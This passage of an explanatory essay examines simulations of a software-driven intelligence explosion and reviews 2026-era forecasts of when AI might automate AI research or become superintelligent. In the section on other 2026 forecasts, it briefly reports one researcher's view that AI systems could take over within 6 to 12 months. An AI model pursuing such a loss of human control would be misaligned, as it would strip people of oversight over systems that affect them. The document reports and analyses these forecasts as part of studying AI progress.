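| Time since the start | Software doublings so far | r | Time for the next doubling | Progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 4.7 months | 15 | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 1.9 years |
| 9.4 months | 30 | 0.79 | 12.3 days | 3.8 years |
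| 12 months | 35 | 0.72 | 17 days | 4.4 years |

Progress accelerates for less than five months, until r falls to 1. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last. At its fastest, software improves only about a third faster than at the start.

If the company kept its initial speed all year without accelerating, it would still complete 32 doublings, or four years' worth of progress. Feedback adds only 0.4 years. So in a typical run, most of the gain comes from suddenly having 900 times as much labour, and the size of that first jump matters more than whether r starts slightly above or below 1. If the initial speed-up is 2 and the other inputs are unchanged, the whole process takes four times as long, and the first year brings only about one year of progress.

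### The results and how far they depend on the inputs

Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants. In one, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, so that retraining does not delay progress. In the other, AI takes over the research gradually, and the simulation starts earlier.

| Version | 3 or more years in one year | 10 or more years in one year | 3 or more years in four months | 10 or more years in four months |
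|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 56% | 17% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

The chance of three or more years of progress in one year hardly changes. The chance of ten or more nearly doubles with gradual automation, presumably because that variant uses a higher middle value for r (1.7) and puts the limit three orders of magnitude further away. The 20% figure is therefore much less secure than the 60% figure. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

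AI systems can improve a lot in three years. GPT-2 came out about three years before the first ChatGPT, and OpenAI's o3 followed roughly three years after that. The simulated progress would start from systems that already match the company's researchers.

### Do the conversions agree?

The simulation measures progress in software doublings, orders of magnitude and years, and most of the conversions between them are consistent. Effective compute doubles four times a year, and better software accounts for two of those doublings. Davidson and Houlden count each of these two as two software doublings, because more efficient training also produces a more capable AI, which they judge to be about as useful as doubling the number of copies again. Software therefore doubles four times a year, or once every three months. A year of overall AI progress, from software and computation together, is worth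 eight software doublings.

However, a footnote about the limit is confusing. It converts each year of distance into four doublings, presumably of effective compute, each equivalent to two software doublings. If the footnote meant software doublings, the most distant limit in the main version, 16 years away, would come after 64 of them, which is only eight years of progress. No run could then reach ten years of progress, but about a fifth of them do.

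Davidson and Houlden treat a year of progress as one order of magnitude, a factor of 10, but the simulation uses four doublings, a factor of 16. Their middle limit of "11 orders of magnitude" is therefore 13.2 at the simulation's rate. Setting the limit to exactly 11 orders of magnitude makes little difference to the first year, in which the run with middle values completes about 33 doublings instead of 35. The choice of rate has a larger effect on how soon a run reaches a fixed threshold.

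### From effective compute to copies, speed and skill

Greenblatt's middle estimate is that effective compute would grow a million-fold in the first year after full automation. A company could use better algorithms to run more copies of an AI, run them faster or make them more skilled. He suggests that each tenfold gain in effective compute might allow all three at once, with 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession, such as rising from 1,000th best to 50th best.

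| | At full automation | After a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill at AI research | About the 10th best human | Best of about 10 million Earths |

Greenblatt rounded up generously to get 4 billion workers. Six tenfold gains multiply the number of copies by 3^6 = 729 and their speed by 1.25^6 = 3.8, which gives about 2.8 billion. The starting speed of 50 times is also a guess. It multiplies 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for using a cheaper, faster model where possible, then rounds the result from 60 down to 50.

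A million-fold gain in effective compute thus multiplies the amount of work by only a few thousand. The rest of the gain goes into skill, where it is much harder to measure. Greenblatt thinks rank understates progress beyond the human range. He argues that the best Go program developers could build now would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. He prefers standard deviations, which measure how far a score lies from the average compared with the usual spread. On an exam with normally distributed scores, a score one standard deviation above the average beats 84% of people, and a score two standard deviations above beats 98%.

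Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises capability by about 1.2 standard deviations, based partly on exam results. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT law exam and 1.9 on a calculus exam. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people suggest larger gains, of 2 to 6 standard deviations, but Greenblatt gives them less weight. The evidence is thin, because exams cover a narrow part of professional work and all of these systems were still within the human range on most tasks.

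Six tenfold gains would add 7.2 standard deviations and leave the AI about 6 above the best human. That lead is somewhat larger than the gap between the best person in a profession of two million and the median member, which is about 5. Measured by rank, the same million-fold gain would give a lead less than half as large. It would put the AI level with the best person on 10 million Earths, who would be only about 2.4 standard deviations above the best person on ours.

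A given distance on either scale also matters more in some fields than in others. The best AI researchers achieve much more than median ones, so extra skill may be very valuable in AI research. In other fields, even a system far more skilled than the best human might achieve little more. Greenblatt accepts that returns to skill could fall sharply just beyond the human range, even if they show no sign of falling within it.

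He also suggests a check that avoids converting compute into skill. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. Five more years at that pace would add 2.5 gaps of the same size. But if AI had tripled the pace of progress for one of those two years, the gap would represent four years of ordinary progress, and five more years at the ordinary pace would add only 1.25 gaps.

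### Which thresholds would such a gain pass?

AI could supply enough labour to pass Genewein and colleagues' threshold at the start. A million worker-equivalents, each nearly as good as the best human researchers, would exceed the 200,000 expert-years a year that a group of 20,000 would require. But the threshold covers virtually all tasks, whereas these workers are experts in AI research. They would also have to divide up a single problem efficiently, which is hard. By Davidson and Houlden's own figures, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast.

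AI Futures' threshold for AI research is a million times higher in rank than the best human. At Greenblatt's rate of a 20-fold rise in rank for each tenfold gain in effective compute, reaching it would take 4.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute. The gap can also be measured in standard deviations. In Greenblatt's example, the median employee and the best few are about 3 standard deviations apart. Twice that gap is 6 standard deviations, which would take 5 orders of magnitude at the rate he assumes for standard deviations. The two estimates are close, but both depend on his guesses.

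Davidson and Houlden's AI starts lower, at the level of the company's average researcher. They put the threshold about six orders of magnitude, or six years of progress, above that level. In the run with middle values, AI gains six orders of magnitude in about 15 months but takes about 26 months to make six years of progress, if each year of progress is a 16-fold gain. Either way, reaching the threshold without more chips would take more than a year.

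A million-fold gain cannot be compared with Chalmers's threshold, which requires a system to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. A system 6 standard deviations above the most intelligent human would be extraordinary, but nobody knows whether it would meet the threshold, because nobody knows how many standard deviations separate that person from a mouse.

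### Could the gain be much smaller or much larger?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that improving software alone would produce a large gain in capability. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that an acceleration lasts only until the company runs short of computation for experiments. How soon this happens depends on how easily labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, at which more labour always helps. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually caps progress.

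If labour and experiments have equal weight and experiments stay fixed, 900 times as much labour multiplies research effort by 30 when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. When the elasticity is 0.7, it multiplies research effort by only about 4.5, and even unlimited labour could not raise that above about 5. Erdil and Barnett point out that economists have estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They calculate that a software-only explosion would end after less than a tenfold improvement at this value.

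Erdil and Barnett's mechanism is sound, but factories are weak evidence about AI research, and they admit that no good estimate exists for AI. In 2025 they also argued that programmers had already automated much of their work without any dramatic acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast weakens that argument but doesn't refute the main one, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing at the same time. Their limit applies only to software gains on fixed hardware. They expect AI to automate most of the economy, including chip production, and think economic growth could become at least ten times as fast as today.

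Other forecasts are higher than Davidson and Houlden's. In *AI 2027*, the scenario from AI Futures, a superhuman coder leads to a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months, and AI becomes superintelligent in every cognitive field five months after that. Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion puts this at about ten years of progress in 13 months. They put the chance of even faster progress at about 20%.

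There is also a good case for a wider upper range. The main version of the simulation places the limit at most 16 years of progress away, so it rules out any larger gain, although nobody knows where the limit is. The simulation also assumes that progress follows smooth trends, which Davidson and Houlden admit understates the chance of extreme results in both directions. They consider 30 years of progress in one year possible only if the limit is extremely distant or AI discovers a fundamentally better approach, and they think a new approach is more likely.

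Holding the number of chips fixed also makes the estimate conservative. Growth in computation accounts for half of recent progress, so if that growth continued, it would add about half a year of progress each year and allow more experiments. Assuming that people never slow the work down makes the estimate less conservative. If a company stopped for three months to test each new system, the run with middle values would take much longer than a year to produce 4.4 years of progress, however quickly the AI worked between the pauses.

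## How likely and how soon do forecasters think superintelligence is?

Few published forecasts give a date for superintelligence. Most concern an earlier event, such as AI that can do every human task or all AI research. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities for the size of a software explosion have no dates, because they apply only once AI does all AI research. The dates forecasters give range from 2027 to the next century, and much of that range comes from their predicting different events.

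### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large expert survey in early 2026.

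The survey also included an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half the respondents thought this argument was at least as likely as not to be broadly correct.

Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. The two answers are inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by noting that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. More probably, the phrase "every occupation" made respondents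 think of specific jobs, such as nurse or judge, that "every task" did not bring to mind.

Forecasts for the same event can differ by 10 to 15 years depending on the form of the question. Some researchers gave the year in which the probability would reach 50%, and others gave the probability for a particular year. Answers that depend this much on the question's form are poor evidence for any date. The researchers also gave them before reasoning models existed.

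### *AI 2027* and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained in an added note that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The most likely year for AGI can differ a lot from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total chance reaches 50%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers compared the forecasters' old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was.

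The table shows the median dates that two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have given for AGI. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much stricter standard than matching the median human.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
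| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The first entry is rough, because Kokotajlo's forecast in 2018 was a 30% chance by 2040. Both forecasters moved their dates decades closer as language models improved, then later by a few years in 2025, then closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. It was also partly a change of judgement, because Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the time horizon required for full automation of coding from three years to one.

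### The AI Futures Model

These dates come partly from the AI Futures Model, which projects the growth of effective compute, including the growth that AI adds by doing research. The forecasters who built it then adjust the results by judgement. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole software staff.

The original version estimated when this would happen by extrapolating METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized that method because a single parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33.

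In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo's figures show how the second works in its simplest form:

- Programmers currently work 2 times as fast with AI, which is 1 more than without it.
- This excess doubles every five months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19.

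That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. But the present speed-up is hard to measure. If it is only 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the excess starts at 0.04 and needs 8.9 doublings, which moves the date to spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards the answers they expected.

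### From automated coding to superintelligence

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview published in August but evidently recorded before the April revision, Lifland gave a median estimate of two years from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of ten years or slightly more. His median date for superintelligence, by the AI Futures group's demanding threshold, was about 2036.

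The gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the events. Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and for expert-level AI were about three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. For example, suppose that automating coding and the step after it are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 years, independently of each other. The median for each step is 2 years, but the median total is 13 years, the middle of nine equally likely totals (2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24), because a delay in either step makes the total long. The median dates for completing the two steps are therefore 11 years apart, although the median time between them is 2 years.

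Lifland told AXRP that a fast intelligence explosion would probably come from improvements in AI's research taste, and that how quickly AI acquires it matters most. Almost nobody had published research on how quickly this happens. By August, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate of this rate. The same revision made very fast explosions less likely, because the forecasting model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better software.

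The November revision was much larger. In August, the group had judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. METR then published an estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially, they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that could take over all of a company's AI research. Even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

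This forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the acceleration were only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI would contribute a speed-up of about 1.2 times, instead of the 1.7 times the group used. The forecast is also about AI research, not superintelligence. If Lifland's earlier interval still holds, superintelligence could follow within a couple of years or take more than a decade.

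### Other forecasts from 2026

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's forecast is about loss of control, which might not require superintelligence, so it isn't directly comparable to Patel's.

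Before GPT-6 came out, Todd thought there was about a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Both forecasts are much more cautious than the AI Futures group's latest one.

As of September 4, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. This date probably comes from the stronger of Metaculus's two AGI questions, which includes a robotics test. AI could therefore outperform every expert at computer-based work without meeting that question's definition of AGI.

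The two sets of forecasts also differ in how they treat political decisions. Since August, the AI Futures group has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas Metaculus asks what will actually happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening in 2027 if nobody slows development, and that there is a 25% chance governments or companies will slow it enough to prevent the event. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 60% = 45%. A forecast of 60% that assumes no slowdown and a forecast of 45% that allows for one may therefore reflect the same views.

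### How older forecasts have fared

In 2010, Chalmers listed several earlier predictions, including one by the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The table also includes Chalmers's own expectation and a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Failed |
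| Moravec (1988) | Human-level AI | 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky (1996) | A singularity | By 2021 | Failed |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI | By 2030 | Depends on the definition |
| Chalmers (2010) | Human-level AI | Surprising before 2040 | Depends on the definition |

If human-level AI means matching the median human at most cognitive tasks, Kurzweil was probably right and Chalmers was probably wrong. If it means matching skilled adults at nearly everything, Kurzweil's forecast has until 2030 to come true, and Chalmers's expectation could still prove correct. Vinge's forecast remains open if it means intelligence superior to ours in all areas. AI has already exceeded human ability in parts of mathematics, but that is much narrower than what Vinge's forecast would require on this reading.

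The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident early dates. But I. J. Good wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by the end of the twentieth century, and a forecast like that can turn out wrong without having been unreasonable. Forecasters have also predicted too little progress. In 2022, Lifland admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. A list of famous predictions is poor evidence of how often forecasters err in either direction, because people remember the striking ones.

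### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts say superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. No outcome could prove that wrong, because "may" is compatible with any probability above zero. A forecast can be scored only if it gives a probability, a deadline, and an event that an outsider could recognise.

Anthropic predicts "powerful AI" by early 2027 but gives no precise test for it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction and tries to make its description specific enough to be proven false. It concludes that the prediction is unlikely to come true. It also calls the lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate, because they would have let people check Anthropic's reasoning before the deadline.

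The AI Futures group's milestones are more precise but hard to observe. A company is unlikely to fire all its researchers just to test whether it needs them, so a judge would have to rely on the company's private opinion or on a substitute test. The group's condition also needs a definition, because if a company paused training for two months and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, people could disagree over whether the forecast had failed or had never applied.

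Once the event is clearly defined, a forecast is easy to score. One common method is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, a forecaster who said 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and one who said 70% scores 0.09. If it is not, the scores are reversed. Judging which of them is the better forecaster takes many resolved forecasts, because either could have been lucky on a single event. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

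*AI 2027* made many smaller predictions that people can check now. When the AI Futures Project graded them in August, it found that the early-2026 section on coding automation was accurate, as was the prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind. It judged the mid-2026 section less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its leading AI projects and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. The estimate of 70 to 90% of the predicted pace depends on which measures the group chose to include and how it chose to combine them.
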